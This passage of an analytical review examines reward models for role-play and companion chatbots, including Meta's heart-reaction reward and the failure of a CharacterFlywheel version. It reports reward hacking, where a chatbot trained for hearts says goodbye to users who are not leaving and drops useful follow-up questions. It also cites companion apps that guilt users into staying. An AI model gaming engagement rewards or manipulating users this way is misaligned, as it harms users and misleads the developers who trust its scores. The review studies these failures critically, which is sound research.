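RoleRM averaged 88.3%, nearly 18 points above the best general model. The advertised gain of "over 24%" is relative to that model's score. Some of the lead probably comes from learning this test's definition of good role-play, because annotators ranked the training replies by the same seven capabilities and some training data came from the same datasets, though not the same examples. The final training mixture also included a lot of other data, so the result doesn't isolate the benefit of ranking. The researchers didn't use RoleRM to choose a chatbot's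 replies or to train a chatbot.

### Scoring replies as a group

Comparison also helps when a language model serves as the reward model. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CPO*, examined what happens when a judge scores each role-play reply separately. The same reply might get 0.8 on one occasion and 0.7 or 0.9 on another. GRPO, one of the reinforcement learning methods Chai has used, can magnify such noise because it rescales the scores within each group of replies:

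advantage = (reply's score − group average) / group standard deviation

Training favours replies with a positive advantage. If three replies score 0.50, 0.51 and 0.50, their advantages are −0.71, 1.41 and −0.71. Scores of 0.50, 0.90 and 0.50 give the same advantages, so a meaningless difference of 0.01 can change the policy as much as a real difference of 0.40.

In comparative policy optimisation, the judge reads the whole group of replies and ranks them before assigning scores. A penalty on overlong replies stops the policy from getting higher scores just by writing more. On five replies to each of 50 conversations, group scoring raised the correlation with human scores from 0.44 to 0.69 for DeepSeek-R1, the best judge, and from 0.30 to 0.51 for GPT-4o.

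The effect on trained chatbots was smaller. On CharacterEval, a Chinese role-play benchmark, one small model scored 3.36 with group scoring and 3.30 with ordinary GRPO. Two other models scored no higher after reinforcement learning than before it. In two human comparisons of about 50 dialogues each, the group-scored chatbot won 54% and lost 39% in one, and won 58% and lost 36% in the other. These differences could be due to chance.

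The graduate students judging those dialogues agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.47, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Such disagreement limits what any reward model can learn from the labels, as Meta's team also found. In a separate set of 200 comparisons, DeepSeek-R1 matched the human verdict 73.9% of the time when all five annotators agreed. When only three of the five agreed, none of the models Ye and colleagues tested as judges matched the verdict more than 44% of the time.

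### Do annotators and users want the same thing?

Research on role-play relies heavily on small groups of trained judges. *DynSess* (2026) treats three annotators' scores of 50-turn chats as the ground truth for testing automatic judges, and *Improving General Role-Playing Agents via Psychology-Grounded Reasoning and Role-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) had five PhD candidates compare chatbots on 20 scenes. Such judges may not favour the replies that bring users back.

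The most direct evidence comes from *Unveiling the Secrets of Engaging Conversations* (2024), which studied 53 pairs of models from A/B tests on a public role-play platform in 2023. In each pair, one model had retained more users than the other. The study sampled 1,000 conversations per model and checked which features were more common in the models with higher retention.

Models that kept to a character's personality retained more users, and RoleRM's annotators also had to reward this. Reply length had the strongest link with retention, and some of the winning models averaged over 100 words per reply, but RoleRM's guidelines penalise wordy replies, typically those over about 80 words. Repetition was also linked to higher retention, though the guidelines list it as a reason to rank a reply last. Much of this repetition was in descriptions of gestures and surroundings, which may have kept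 the scene steady while the dialogue moved on.

Empathy, which the guidelines reward, had no detectable link with retention. The researchers suggest that users often act out emotions as part of the story, so a cold answer may suit the scene. Consistency with the character's factual background had no detectable link either, perhaps because only 14.2% of the sampled conversation segments touched on such facts. Proactivity also had no clear effect, but it mostly meant asking for clarification or preferences, so the result is weak evidence about whether users like a character who advances the plot.

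These are correlations. A more capable model may both write longer replies and retain more users, and the researchers tested each feature separately, so they couldn't tell which one mattered. The best length has probably also changed since 2023, when characters in the data averaged 62 words per message. MiniMax finds that many newer models ramble as a chat goes on, and it trained M2-her to be brief. Users may now want shorter replies even if they wanted longer ones then.

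In a direct test, annotators would rank several draft replies, each user would see one at random, and researchers would check whether the drafts ranked highest led to fewer retries and more return visits. Few researchers could run this test, because retention and user ratings are available only to those who already have a popular service, as *PingPong* (2024) points out. MiniMax has both the annotators and the users, but has published no such comparison.

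## Meta AI: training a chatbot to earn heart reactions

Unlike MiniMax, Han and colleagues published a test of what preference learning did to a chatbot, in this case Meta AI, Meta's general-purpose assistant. Using reactions from ordinary users, they trained a reward model to predict heart reactions. They then trained two versions of the chatbot to score higher on it and tested both on live users. Heart reactions rose by as much as 28%, but the chatbot also began saying goodbye to users who weren't ending the conversation.

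### Why hearts

A Meta AI user leaves a heart by holding a finger on a reply and selecting the symbol. The researchers wanted a signal that was plentiful enough to train on, clearly positive or negative, and linked to long-term satisfaction. They used retention as the measure of long-term satisfaction, counting a user as retained if they were still active 8 to 14 days after their first day. Hearts had the strongest positive link with retention, thumbs-up a weaker one, and thumbs-down a negative one.

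The analysis controlled for how many prompts and image requests each user made on the first day. These controls matter because heavy users have more chances to leave a heart and are probably keener on the product. But a user who came for companionship might both tap hearts and return, whatever the replies were like. The analysis therefore shows that people who leave hearts tend to come back, not that a chatbot that earns more hearts will bring more people back. The researchers could have checked this in the live test, but they report no retention figures for it.

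About 0.1% of messages get a heart, so a random sample of one million would contain around 1,000 messages with hearts. Han and colleagues built a training set of one million examples, of which 100,000 (10%) had hearts. Collecting 100,000 different messages with hearts would take a pool of about 100 million messages.

Raising the share of hearts also inflates the scores, because it multiplies the predicted odds of a heart by (0.1/0.9) / (0.001/0.999), or about 111. A reply with a real 0.1% chance of a heart should therefore score about 10%. This doesn't affect the ranking of replies, but it means the scores are not live heart rates. Relative changes are roughly comparable when scores are low, because doubling a small real chance nearly doubles the score.

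### Predicting hearts for ten earlier chatbots

The heart model, called P[Love], is a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. It reached its AUROC of 0.85 on 5,000 conversations from after the last training example. At the natural rate, 5,000 messages would include about five hearts, which is too few for a useful test. This set presumably had extra hearts too, though the paper doesn't report this. Scores correlated only weakly with reply length (0.10), which is reassuring because a preference for long replies is easy to exploit.

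A second test is more persuasive. The researchers had ten earlier versions of the chatbot answer the same 10,000 prompts and averaged the heart model's scores for each version. These averages had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in the rate of heart reactions that each version had produced in its A/B test.

Recognising the type of conversation may have inflated the AUROC, but it can't explain this result, because every chatbot answered the same prompts. The heart model must have detected something in the replies. But a general difference in warmth between chatbots would be enough to produce the result, so it doesn't show that the model can rank four drafts from the same chatbot. Ten chatbots are also a small sample, and a rough calculation gives a margin of error from 0.80 to 0.99. The researchers removed the numbers from their graph, so readers can't see how much the ten differed.

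Han and colleagues suggest using the score to block releases that would lower the rate of heart reactions, alongside separate checks on helpfulness, facts and safety. That seems reasonable for chatbots like those ten. But nobody had trained any of the ten to earn hearts, so the correlation is little evidence that the score stays reliable once a chatbot is optimised for it.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) bases its definition of reward hacking on this problem. It calls a reward a proxy if it correlates with the true goal on the behaviour of some starting policy. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the policy worse at the true goal than it was at the start. In one example, a traffic simulator, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes as long as the cars drive the way people do. Training a policy to maximise average speed broke this correlation,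 and commutes got longer. The same pattern appeared in three other settings, including training a language model on a learned reward.

A heart model could have a similar flaw without anyone noticing. If farewells tend to get hearts, scoring them highly makes the model's predictions more accurate. The high scores do no harm until they are used to train a chatbot, which is then rewarded for saying goodbye more often.

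### Three rewards on separate prompts

The policy was Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, already trained to follow instructions. Han and colleagues trained it with three reward models, each on its own prompts:

- The helpfulness model learned from annotators' comparisons of replies. It scored replies to instruction and reasoning prompts.
- The safety model learned from annotators' judgements of harmful replies. It scored replies to prompts meant to provoke them.
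- The heart model scored replies to prompts from Meta AI's users.

Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3 in every run. The weight on heart reactions was 0 for the baseline, 0.1 for a "moderate" version and 0.3 for an "aggressive" one. The paper describes the last two as 10% and 30%, but they are 9% and 23% of the total weight.

The training method comes from *The Perfect Blend* (Xu, Helenowski and colleagues, 2024), an earlier Meta paper with some of the same authors. Its "user engagement" reward came from annotators who marked replies as liked or disliked, and hearts from real users now replace those labels. The policy generates several replies to each prompt. Judges, which may be simple rules or language models, discard replies that break a requirement, such as wrong maths answers. The method also discards replies that the starting model would have been very unlikely to generate.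 It then trains the policy on the highest-scoring reply that remains, and combines the updates from the different sets of prompts in a weighted sum.

Han and colleagues sampled four replies per prompt and trained for about 10,000 steps with 128 examples each, which took one to two days on 256 Nvidia H100 chips. They found that hearts and helpfulness generally went together, but hearts conflicted with safety.

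Han and colleagues don't discuss one drawback of keeping the prompts separate. The heart model alone picks the best reply to a heart prompt. The helpfulness model affects the policy only through other prompts, and the paper mentions no judge that discards unhelpful replies to heart prompts. If a user types nonsense and one of the four drafts is a cheerful goodbye, only the limit on how far the policy may drift from its starting point works against that draft.

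### What happened with live users

The researchers randomly assigned users to one of the three versions and recorded at least a million prompts for each. The table combines the live results with the offline measurements.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart weight | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Average heart score, fixed prompts | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Rise in heart score | – | +17.6% | +32.6% |
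| Rise in live heart rate (95% interval) | – | +9.7% (0.7 to 18.7) | +28% (18.7 to 37.4) |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The baseline earned about 1,000 hearts per million prompts, the moderate version 1,097 and the aggressive version 1,280. The aggressive version's 28% rise is therefore 28 more hearts per 100,000 prompts.

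The intervals are probably too narrow. Han and colleagues treat every prompt as an independent trial, but they assigned versions by user, and some users leave many more hearts than others. If the moderate version's interval were 8% wider, it would include zero. The aggressive version's gain is large enough that a much wider interval would still exclude zero.

The heart model predicted a larger rise in hearts than users gave, 17.6% against 9.7% for the moderate version and 32.6% against 28% for the aggressive one. These gaps are only weak evidence that over-optimisation had begun. The predictions come from a fixed set of prompts and the live rates from whatever users asked, so even a perfect heart model could mispredict the live rates. Both predictions also fall inside the intervals for the live results. Between the moderate and aggressive versions, the score rose by 13% and live hearts by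 17%, whereas under over-optimisation one would expect the score to rise faster than hearts.

The paper reports that the aggressive version's helpfulness score fell by 16%, but only differences between scores are meaningful on a Bradley–Terry scale. If these are raw scores, the difference of 0.25 implies that annotators would prefer the baseline's reply to the aggressive version's about 56% of the time, and to the moderate version's about 52% of the time. That is a real loss, though smaller than 16% suggests. The scores are also a reward model's estimates, and the paper doesn't report whether people found the replies less helpful.

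Han and colleagues attribute the fall to a limit on how much training can optimise at once, so more weight on hearts leaves less for everything else. Hearts and helpfulness, which had usually gone together, may also have come into conflict as that weight increased. A training run that gave the extra weight to a neutral task instead could distinguish the two explanations.

Safety violations rose by 1.4 points in the moderate version and didn't rise further when the heart weight tripled. Refusals of harmless requests fell slightly in both versions. It's hard to tell whether any of these differences is more than noise without knowing the number of test prompts.

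Replies changed most visibly in tone, becoming more cheerful and using more exclamation marks, but their average length changed by no more than 2%. Among the ten most common uses of the assistant, hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, the kinds of chat in which people already left hearts.

### How the chatbot learned to say goodbye

Users often leave a heart as they finish a conversation. Han and colleagues found that messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart.

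A chatbot usually says "bye" because the user has just said it, and the user may be thanking it for the whole conversation, so the goodbye itself probably isn't what pleased these users. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, searched chats from three services for farewells and found them in 23% of conversations on one and about 12% on the other two. Conversations with more messages were more likely to include a farewell, and more than half of very long ones did. People who say goodbye to a chatbot are therefore disproportionately those who talked to it at length.

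The heart model can't distinguish hearts given for the whole conversation from hearts given for the reply, and it learned to score goodbyes highly. The policy can get a high score by writing a goodbye, even though it can't make the user have a good conversation and then leave.

In one of the paper's examples, a user types gibberish four times and then "ok". The aggressive version answers every message with a farewell, although the user never says they are leaving. It promises to be there if the user needs anything, and once wishes them a fantastic rest of their Saturday. Han and colleagues saw this most often when a prompt was unclear or made no definite request, situations in which a useful assistant would ask what the user meant.

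Both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Some of the missing questions were stock endings such as "How can I help you further?", which few users will miss. Others were useful. When a user said they were unhappy, the baseline finished by asking what was on their mind, whereas a higher-scoring reply ended with a list of places to get support. The signals tested on BlenderBot produced more questions, because all of them required the user to write back. Users can give a heart without writing back, and they may be more likely to give one when a reply sounds finished.

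The paper reports visible reward hacking only in the aggressive version, because the moderate one didn't repeat its goodbyes. That seems too generous to the moderate version. By the time the heart weight reached 0.1, the share of messages with "bye" had already made more than half of its total rise, and follow-up questions had halved. In one of the paper's sample comparisons with the baseline, the moderate version answers a greeting by saying how nice it was to chat and wishing the user a wonderful day.

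A company watching only the heart rate would have considered the launch a success, because the rate rose 28%. The extra goodbyes explain little of that rise. Even if each additional "bye" message were twice as likely as average to get a heart, the increase from 0.72% to 2.8% of messages would raise the overall heart rate by only about 2%. Most of the rise must come from something else, probably the warmer tone, perhaps along with closing phrases that don't contain "bye".

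When a user says goodbye, the heart model favours a reply that lets them go, but a reward model trained on Chai's continuation label would score a reply that keeps them talking as a success. De Freitas and colleagues tested how six companion apps, including Chai and Talkie, respond to a goodbye. In 37% of cases the chatbot tried to keep the user from leaving, for instance by making them feel guilty or hinting that it had something else to tell them. In experiments, such replies increased users' engagement after saying goodbye by up to 14 times, driven by curiosity and anger, not enjoyment. The study didn't establish how the apps came to behave this way.

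### Refusals and facts

The heart model sometimes gave low scores to correct refusals. Han and colleagues tried filtering the training data with a small safety classifier, but this helped only marginally, so they left most of the data unchanged and relied on the safety reward to compensate.

In WildReward, by contrast, correcting a few hundred labels completely changed how the reward model scored refusals. This may have worked because a complaint about a justified refusal is a wrong label if the aim is to measure good replies, so someone can correct it. But a refusal without a heart is an accurate record, because people don't put hearts on refusals. Any model that predicts hearts well will therefore score refusals low, however clean its data are. That low score has to be offset by another reward, or avoided with a rule that keeps the heart model from scoring refusals.

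Users gave hearts to some answers that seemed correct, but the heart model was also poor at telling true answers from false ones. Users who ask a question usually can't check the answer before reacting to it, so a heart reflects how the answer came across. The highest-scoring replies were mostly emotional, including one with the message that the user should keep shining their light and know that they were loved. Han and colleagues concluded that the model was probably useful only for improving tone or style.

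### Rewarding hearts only when the reply is helpful

To stop the goodbyes, the researchers suggest rewarding hearts only when the reply also has a high helpfulness score, instead of adding the rewards together. A helpfulness model should accept a goodbye when the user is leaving and reject one in reply to a greeting. They didn't test the idea.

A fixed threshold wouldn't work well here, because Bradley–Terry scores aren't comparable across prompts. Xu and colleagues' framework already contains a remedy, which is to compare each reply with a baseline reply to the same prompt:

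calibrated score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_reply − r_baseline)))

The calibrated score estimates the chance that a person would prefer the new reply to the starting model's reply. Suppose a user types gibberish, and the starting model's reply has a helpfulness score of 1.4. A goodbye that scores 0.2 for helpfulness gets a calibrated score of 0.23, and a polite request to rephrase that scores 1.5 gets 0.52. If replies need a calibrated score of at least 0.5 to qualify, the goodbye is excluded, no matter how many hearts it might earn.

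Other experiments suggest that a condition like this works better than adjusting the weights. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a model on maths problems with equal rewards for accuracy, formatting and length. Within five training steps, the total reward rose from 1.45 to 1.97 while accuracy fell from 26% to 9%, because short, neatly formatted wrong answers were easier to produce than right ones.

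*Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches by training a small model to give correct and brief answers. When the two rewards were added together, the model got at least one of four attempts right on 22% of problems. Rewarding brevity only when the answer was correct raised this to 58%, and the answers were still 44% shorter than those of a model trained on correctness alone. Lowering the weight on brevity delayed the collapse in accuracy but didn't prevent it, and a weight that was safe for one size of model failed for another. This is a warning for Meta, because Han and colleagues limited the hack mainly by trying different heart weights.

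*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, also reports that such a condition stopped reward hacking, and recommends it over adjusting the weights. It warns that the model learns nothing unless enough replies meet the condition. This would matter less for Meta on gibberish, where learning nothing from hearts would be an improvement, but in ordinary chat a strict condition could remove most of the gain in hearts.

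These results don't transfer directly to Meta's case. In the maths experiments a program can check whether an answer is right, while Meta would be relying on a second reward model that makes errors too. If that model gives little weight to follow-up questions, the chatbot could keep dropping them and still qualify. Meta also applied its rewards to separate prompts, so the chatbot wasn't trading hearts against helpfulness within a single reply, whereas the maths models were trading brevity against accuracy. Simply scoring the heart prompts for helpfulness as well might remove some of the goodbyes.

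Nie and colleagues, who worked on Meta's character chatbots, trained a model to predict hearts but left it out of their final method. They kept only the models that predict continued conversation and thumbs-up, although thumbs also tend to come at the end of a chat.

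## Meta's character chatbots: ageing reward models and the failure of version 12

Nie and colleagues eventually concluded that no user-signal model, including one trained on hearts, was fit to serve as a direct reward in reinforcement learning. *CharacterFlywheel* describes how they reached that conclusion, including a version that failed and the scores that had made it look like the best so far.

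The chatbots are characters from AI Studio, which Meta opened to the US public on 29 July 2024 (Meta, 2024). People could give a character a name, a personality and a tone, then share it on Instagram, Messenger or WhatsApp. In August 2026 Meta stopped letting people create or edit characters, but people can still chat with existing ones.

### A cycle repeated fifteen times

The team built 15 versions between January 2024 and April 2025, seven before the launch and eight after it. All of them started from Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters. After the launch, each version went through the same steps:

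1. Sampling. The team filters conversations with the current version for privacy and safety and drops near-duplicates. No character may supply more than 3% of the sample, and at least 10% must be opening exchanges, because first impressions matter.
2. Annotation. Annotators either read a finished conversation and judge the last reply (static data) or chat with a character themselves and judge each reply as it comes (interactive data). Their main job is to pick the more engaging of two replies. They also flag needless refusals and stock phrases, and rewrite poor replies.
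3. Reward modelling. The team retrains the reward models on all the data collected so far.
4. Training. A fresh copy of Llama 3.1 learns to imitate replies that scored well (rejection sampling). It then gets a small dose of direct preference optimisation for urgent safety and style fixes, followed by reinforcement learning.
5. Testing. A candidate that passes the offline tests goes into a seven-day A/B test, usually with 10% of traffic in each group.

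Two measures decide the A/B test. Engagement breadth is the average share of days on which a user was active, so someone who chats on three days out of seven counts as 0.43. Engagement depth is the average amount of activity per active user, apparently measured in messages sent. Depth can fall without anyone chatting less. If 100 active users send 20 messages each, and a new version attracts ten more people who send four each, the average drops from 20 to about 18.5. A week is also too short to show whether users tire of a chatbot over a month, which was the most useful thing Chai's long test measured.

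The preference model, which has 70 billion parameters, is trained on annotators' choices and provides the main reward. Most of the user-signal models have 8 billion parameters. Each predicts one signal: another message, a heart, a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down or written feedback.

### Accuracy that lasts about a month

Meta had already run into ageing reward models with an earlier chatbot. *Llama 2* (2023), the company's report on it, warns that a reward model's accuracy "can quickly degrade" on the replies of a newer version. Meta therefore collected new comparisons every week, using replies from the latest version.

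Nie and colleagues measured the effect by testing each of four reward models on four batches of comparisons. Each model had been trained on all the comparisons collected up to a certain date in 2024. The table gives pairwise accuracy in per cent, with static data before the slash and interactive data after it.

| Trained on data up to | 23 Sept batch | 18 Oct batch | 18 Nov batch | 29 Dec batch |
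|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September | 72.5 / 60.8 | 57.2 / 50.3 | 55.8 / 50.0 | 57.5 / 51.3 |
| 18 October | 71.5 / 63.4 | 72.1 / 64.4 | 55.7 / 51.0 | 55.5 / 52.1 |
| 18 November | 73.2 / 64.5 | 74.3 / 62.4 | 72.5 / 62.8 | 61.9 / 54.6 |
| 29 December | 74.2 / 64.4 | 73.5 / 63.1 | 75.4 / 64.8 | 74.2 / 66.9 |

On static data, the September model was 22.5 points better than guessing on its own batch and 7.2 points better on October's. On interactive data, its advantage over guessing had almost disappeared a month later. Label noise can't explain the drop, because models trained on the later batches scored well on them.

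A new version of the chatbot came out two to five weeks before each batch, so new replies are an obvious cause. The product also changed, and in the version released on 30 September, characters began sending pictures without being asked, which no annotator had seen them do before.

But the September model lost most of its advantage within a month and then lost no more, scoring about the same on December's batch as on October's. That doesn't look like gradual ageing, because accuracy should have kept falling if the chatbot's replies had drifted steadily away from the training data. The way the team makes its pairs may explain the pattern. The alternative replies come from a pool of chatbots or from special rewriting prompts. If the pool or the prompts changed between batches, a reward model could do well on one batch by learning to recognise which source wrote the better replies, but this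 wouldn't help it on the next. In that case, 72% overstates how well the September model could identify engaging replies even when it was new. Nie and colleagues don't test this explanation.

Either way, a reward model's accuracy on its own batch is a poor guide to its accuracy during reinforcement learning. The policy starts out writing replies much like those in the latest batch, but by the end it writes like the next version. On data from the next version's period, the reward models were only 50% to 62% accurate. Collecting more comparisons of the old version's replies wouldn't fully solve this. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that when a reward model can't represent people's preferences exactly, the best fit to the old replies is generally not the best fit to the new ones, even with unlimited data.

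### Retraining, and what it can miss

Retraining restored accuracy every time. Adding a new batch to the training data raised static accuracy on that batch to between 72% and 74%, and accuracy on older batches never fell by more than two percentage points.

A simulation supports the team's practice of keeping all its old data. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of the same kind of cycle with small models. A much larger reward model stood in for the human annotators, so the researchers could use its scores at any point as the true measure of the policy's replies. Training each new reward model on all the comparisons so far worked better than training it on only the latest ones or on a sample. Most methods gained little after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

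Wolf and colleagues also compared starting points for the policy and found that restarting from the original model each round was the most reliable. A policy that continued from an over-optimised predecessor often couldn't recover. Meta's team restarts from Llama 3.1 for every version, which may be one reason a bad version did no lasting damage. The restart is only partial, though, because the fresh copy imitates replies that earlier versions wrote.

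Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, are more pessimistic about retraining. The next reward model learns from replies the policy writes, so the policy influences its own future scores. Ordinary training ignores that influence. In their analysis, the policy can settle on poor replies that score well, and feedback on those replies strengthens the reward model's mistake. In small experiments, they found this most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent what people wanted. Their correction, tested on a language model with a billion parameters, produced better replies than ordinary repeated training.

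Meta's accuracy figures show no sign of such a collapse, but they couldn't reveal every kind of collapse. If all the current version's replies contain three emoji, annotators' choices between two of them can't show whether three is too many. A reward model could score 74% on such pairs and still rank replies badly when their emoji counts differ.

### Recent prompts and noisy labels

Training prompts also age. Nie and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train two chatbots from the same starting point, one on prompts from conversations with the latest version and the other on prompts from conversations with earlier versions. In an A/B test, the chatbot trained on recent prompts had 10.6% higher engagement depth and 1.6% higher breadth. Switching the training algorithm from an online form of direct preference optimisation to GRPO raised breadth by about as much (1.5%).

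Each prompt is the conversation so far, half of which the chatbot wrote. A policy trained on old prompts therefore practises continuing conversations written partly in a style the chatbot no longer uses. Nie and colleagues give roughly this explanation, and it is plausible. But recent conversations also contain the topics and features that users currently care about, so a policy trained on them might do better even if the chatbot's style had never changed. The report gives no margins of error for this test.

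The team also examined how much disagreement between annotators matters in training. They built three training sets from pairs that three annotators had each judged. The first kept only pairs on which all three agreed, the second kept all three labels for every pair, even when they conflicted, and the third used one randomly chosen label per pair. On unanimous test pairs, models that score one reply at a time all reached about 71% accuracy, within half a point of each other. Models that read both replies together reached between 72% and 73%.

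Contradictory labels therefore did no visible harm in training, although random labels in the test set had hidden nearly all of the improvement. A company with a fixed budget might do best to have one person judge each training pair and three people judge each test pair. Nie and colleagues warn that this may not hold where facts matter, since engagement is largely a matter of taste.

### Version 12

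Version 12 came out on 25 November 2024, a month after version 11, which was very successful. The table shows the eight versions released after the launch. Each win rate compares a version with the one before it and comes from the preference model that scores one reply at a time. User traffic means conversations with the public. Internal traffic means conversations with data vendors, researchers and other testers.

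| Version | Win rate, user traffic | Win rate, internal traffic | Change in breadth | Change in depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 52.2% | 49.7% | −0.4% (± 1.3) | +3.5% (± 4.4) |
| 9 | 53.6% | 59.4% | +1.7% (± 1.0) | +1.4% (± 4.5) |
| 10 | 63.7% | 65.8% | +2.1% (± 1.2) | +3.8% (± 3.5) |
| 11 | 66.5% | 63.7% | +4.5% (± 1.0) | +18.2% (± 2.5) |
| 12 | 70.7% | 43.7% | +0.05% (± 0.4) | −2.9% (± 2.7) |
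| 13 | 58.8% | 57.3% | +2.1% (± 0.6) | +19.4% (± 2.3) |
| 14 | 68.1% | 57.3% | +8.8% (± 2.4) | +11.2% (± 3.9) |
| 15 | 55.7% | 50.3% | +0.4% (± 0.5) | +5.0% (± 1.0) |

Nie and colleagues write that seven of the eight versions improved both measures. By their own figures, six did, because version 8 lowered breadth slightly and version 12 lowered depth.

Version 12 was a mild failure. People used it on as many days as before but did about 3% less with it, a drop only just larger than the margin of error. An influx of casual users could also lower depth, but there is little sign of one because breadth hardly changed. The result was surprising because the reward model had favoured version 12 on user traffic more strongly than any other version, and the gain it predicted should have been large enough to show up in the A/B test.

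The researchers attribute the failure to over-optimisation. They think reinforcement learning pushed the policy towards kinds of reply that were rare in the reward model's training data, where its scores were unreliable. They take the gap between 70.7% and 43.7% as a sign that the policy had adapted to the user conversations used to train the reward model and had got worse elsewhere.

A little arithmetic supports them. Suppose the reward model's mistakes are random, in the sense that they have nothing to do with which version wrote which reply. Then

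measured win rate = w · a + (1 − w) · (1 − a)

where w is the share of prompts on which people would prefer the new version's reply, and a is the chance that the reward model picks the reply people prefer. Random mistakes pull the result towards 50%. If people prefer the new version on 55% of prompts and a is 0.75, the reward model reports only 52.5%.

Even on pairs where all three annotators agreed, the team's trained models were right at most 73% of the time. If the reward model's accuracy, a, were a generous 0.75, a win rate of 70.7% would require people to prefer version 12 on 91% of prompts, which is hard to believe of a chatbot one month newer than its predecessor. Many of the reward model's mistakes must have favoured version 12.

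The same bias appears in milder form before the launch. When annotators compared each pre-launch version with its predecessor, they preferred the new one between 50.2% and 52.5% of the time. The reward model's win rates for the new versions were between 53.6% and 57.6%, about five points higher on average. The comparison is rough because the annotators and the reward model judged different conversations, but random mistakes would have made the reward model's figures lower than the annotators'. Inflated win rates were normal in this project, and version 12 was the extreme case. The report gives no annotator comparisons for the versions after the launch. A hundred would have had a margin of error of about ten points, small enough to tell 70% from 50%.

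### Why one check worked and another didn't

The team used its other preference model, which reads both replies together, partly to catch errors of this kind. But that model gave version 12 a win rate of 66.8% on user traffic, so it didn't reveal a problem. Both types of model learned from the same preference data and probably picked up the same mistakes.

The internal win rate did signal a problem, but it is less clear what it measures. The report's main text describes one reward model's win rates on two sets of conversations, while the graph's caption describes two reward models, one trained on each set. If the text is right, the same reward model scored version 12 as better in conversations with the public and worse in those with testers. The caption implies that the low score came from a separate reward model trained on testers' conversations, which would make it a more independent check.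 *Llama 2* used a similar check, comparing its reward models' scores with those of a more general reward model trained on varied public data. In 2023 those scores had not yet diverged.

According to Nie and colleagues, the visible symptom was a spike in emoji in versions 11 and 12 that made replies look templated. They say they changed the annotation guidelines and the training data to reduce it. But the detailed results show no spike in the share of test replies with an emoji, which was 20.2% in version 10, 15.9% in version 11 and 16.7% in version 12, well below the 27.8% of version 1. Both accounts could be right if the replies with emoji suddenly had many more of them, or if live chats differed from the test prompts, but Nie and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy.

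If emoji use surged, the team's precautions may have contributed. The team discards pairs of replies with very different numbers of emoji, but those pairs could also have taught the reward model that a dozen emoji are too many. Without them, the model's score for an emoji-filled reply has little basis in its training data.

### A limit drawn from one failure

After version 12, the researchers adopted a rule that the reward model's win rate should stay below 65%, and ideally around 60%. They also treat a large gap between the user and internal figures as a warning. They say versions 13 to 15 stayed within the limit and did well, and they take this as support for the rule.

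Version 14 exceeded the 65% limit, with a win rate of 68.1% on user traffic, but had the largest gain in breadth of any version. Version 11, at 66.5%, also exceeded it. A strict 65% limit would therefore have stopped one bad release and two of the three best. The report also mentions a limit of 70%, which would have stopped only the bad release, but with just one failure in the record, any limit between 68.1% and 70.7% would have done the same. Excluding version 12, higher win rates on user traffic went with larger gains in breadth, with a correlation of about 0.85 by a rough calculation, so the score was still informative above 65%.

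The gap between the two win rates distinguishes version 12 more clearly. The gap was 27 points for version 12, 11 for version 14 and less than six for every other version. Version 12 is also the only one with an internal win rate far below 50%. Disagreement between the two win rates is therefore the more promising warning sign, although it is also based on only one case.

There is also some doubt about why version 12 failed. Nie and colleagues cite the failure of "the V12 experiment" as a reason not to use user-signal models directly in reinforcement learning. Their wording suggests that version 12 had used them this way, but they never list the rewards it was trained on. If user signals were part of its reward, then optimizing too hard against the preference model was only part of the cause, and limiting the preference model's win rate addresses only that part.

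### Four biases in the user signals

The researchers give four reasons for keeping the user-signal models out of reinforcement learning.

One problem is called delayed feedback. Users rate the final answer, not the clarifying question that came before it, so a reward model trained on thumbs ratings learns to give clarifying questions low scores and long, immediate answers high ones. Even useful answers often get no rating, because satisfied users leave without giving one. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) found positive feedback in only 1.25% of user messages and gives the same explanation.

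Users give many of their thumbs-up at the end of a chat, so the model also learns to reward closing pleasantries, as Han and colleagues' heart model learned to reward "bye". Nie and colleagues compare this bias to the sycophancy that OpenAI found in ChatGPT.

The other two biases concern the conversation more than the reply. Approval rates differ by type of chat, for example between romantic role-play and image requests, so the models could use the type as a shortcut. The user-signal models also gave too much weight to the mood of earlier turns. A user who has been laughing for ten messages will probably like the next reply, whatever it says.

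Of these four, delayed feedback and endings change which of two replies to the same message scores higher, so a policy can exploit them immediately by skipping the question or adding a thank-you. The type of chat and the mood of earlier turns are the same for every reply to a given message, so they cancel out when GRPO compares the replies. But if a user-signal model bases most of its score on them, its scores for those replies may differ only by tiny, arbitrary amounts, which GRPO would magnify if that model were the only reward.

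Nie and colleagues explain each of the four biases in a sentence or two. The explanations are credible because they fit what happened at Meta AI, but the researchers don't measure how large any of the biases is. They also don't report how accurately the user-signal models predicted anything, or how a chatbot trained on one of them behaved.

The paper also reports a small study in which the scores for continuing the chat and for thumbs-up agreed well with the preference model about which versions were better. Both scores rose from version 7 to version 12. This is weaker support for the user signals than it seems, because the trend includes version 12, which failed. If the scores were still rising at version 12, the user-signal models overrated it, as the preference model did.

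### What the user-signal models do now

The team kept two models, which predict whether the user will continue the chat and whether they will give a thumbs-up, and uses their scores as additional signals when ranking candidate replies for rejection sampling. Earlier versions and some larger related models generate the candidates.

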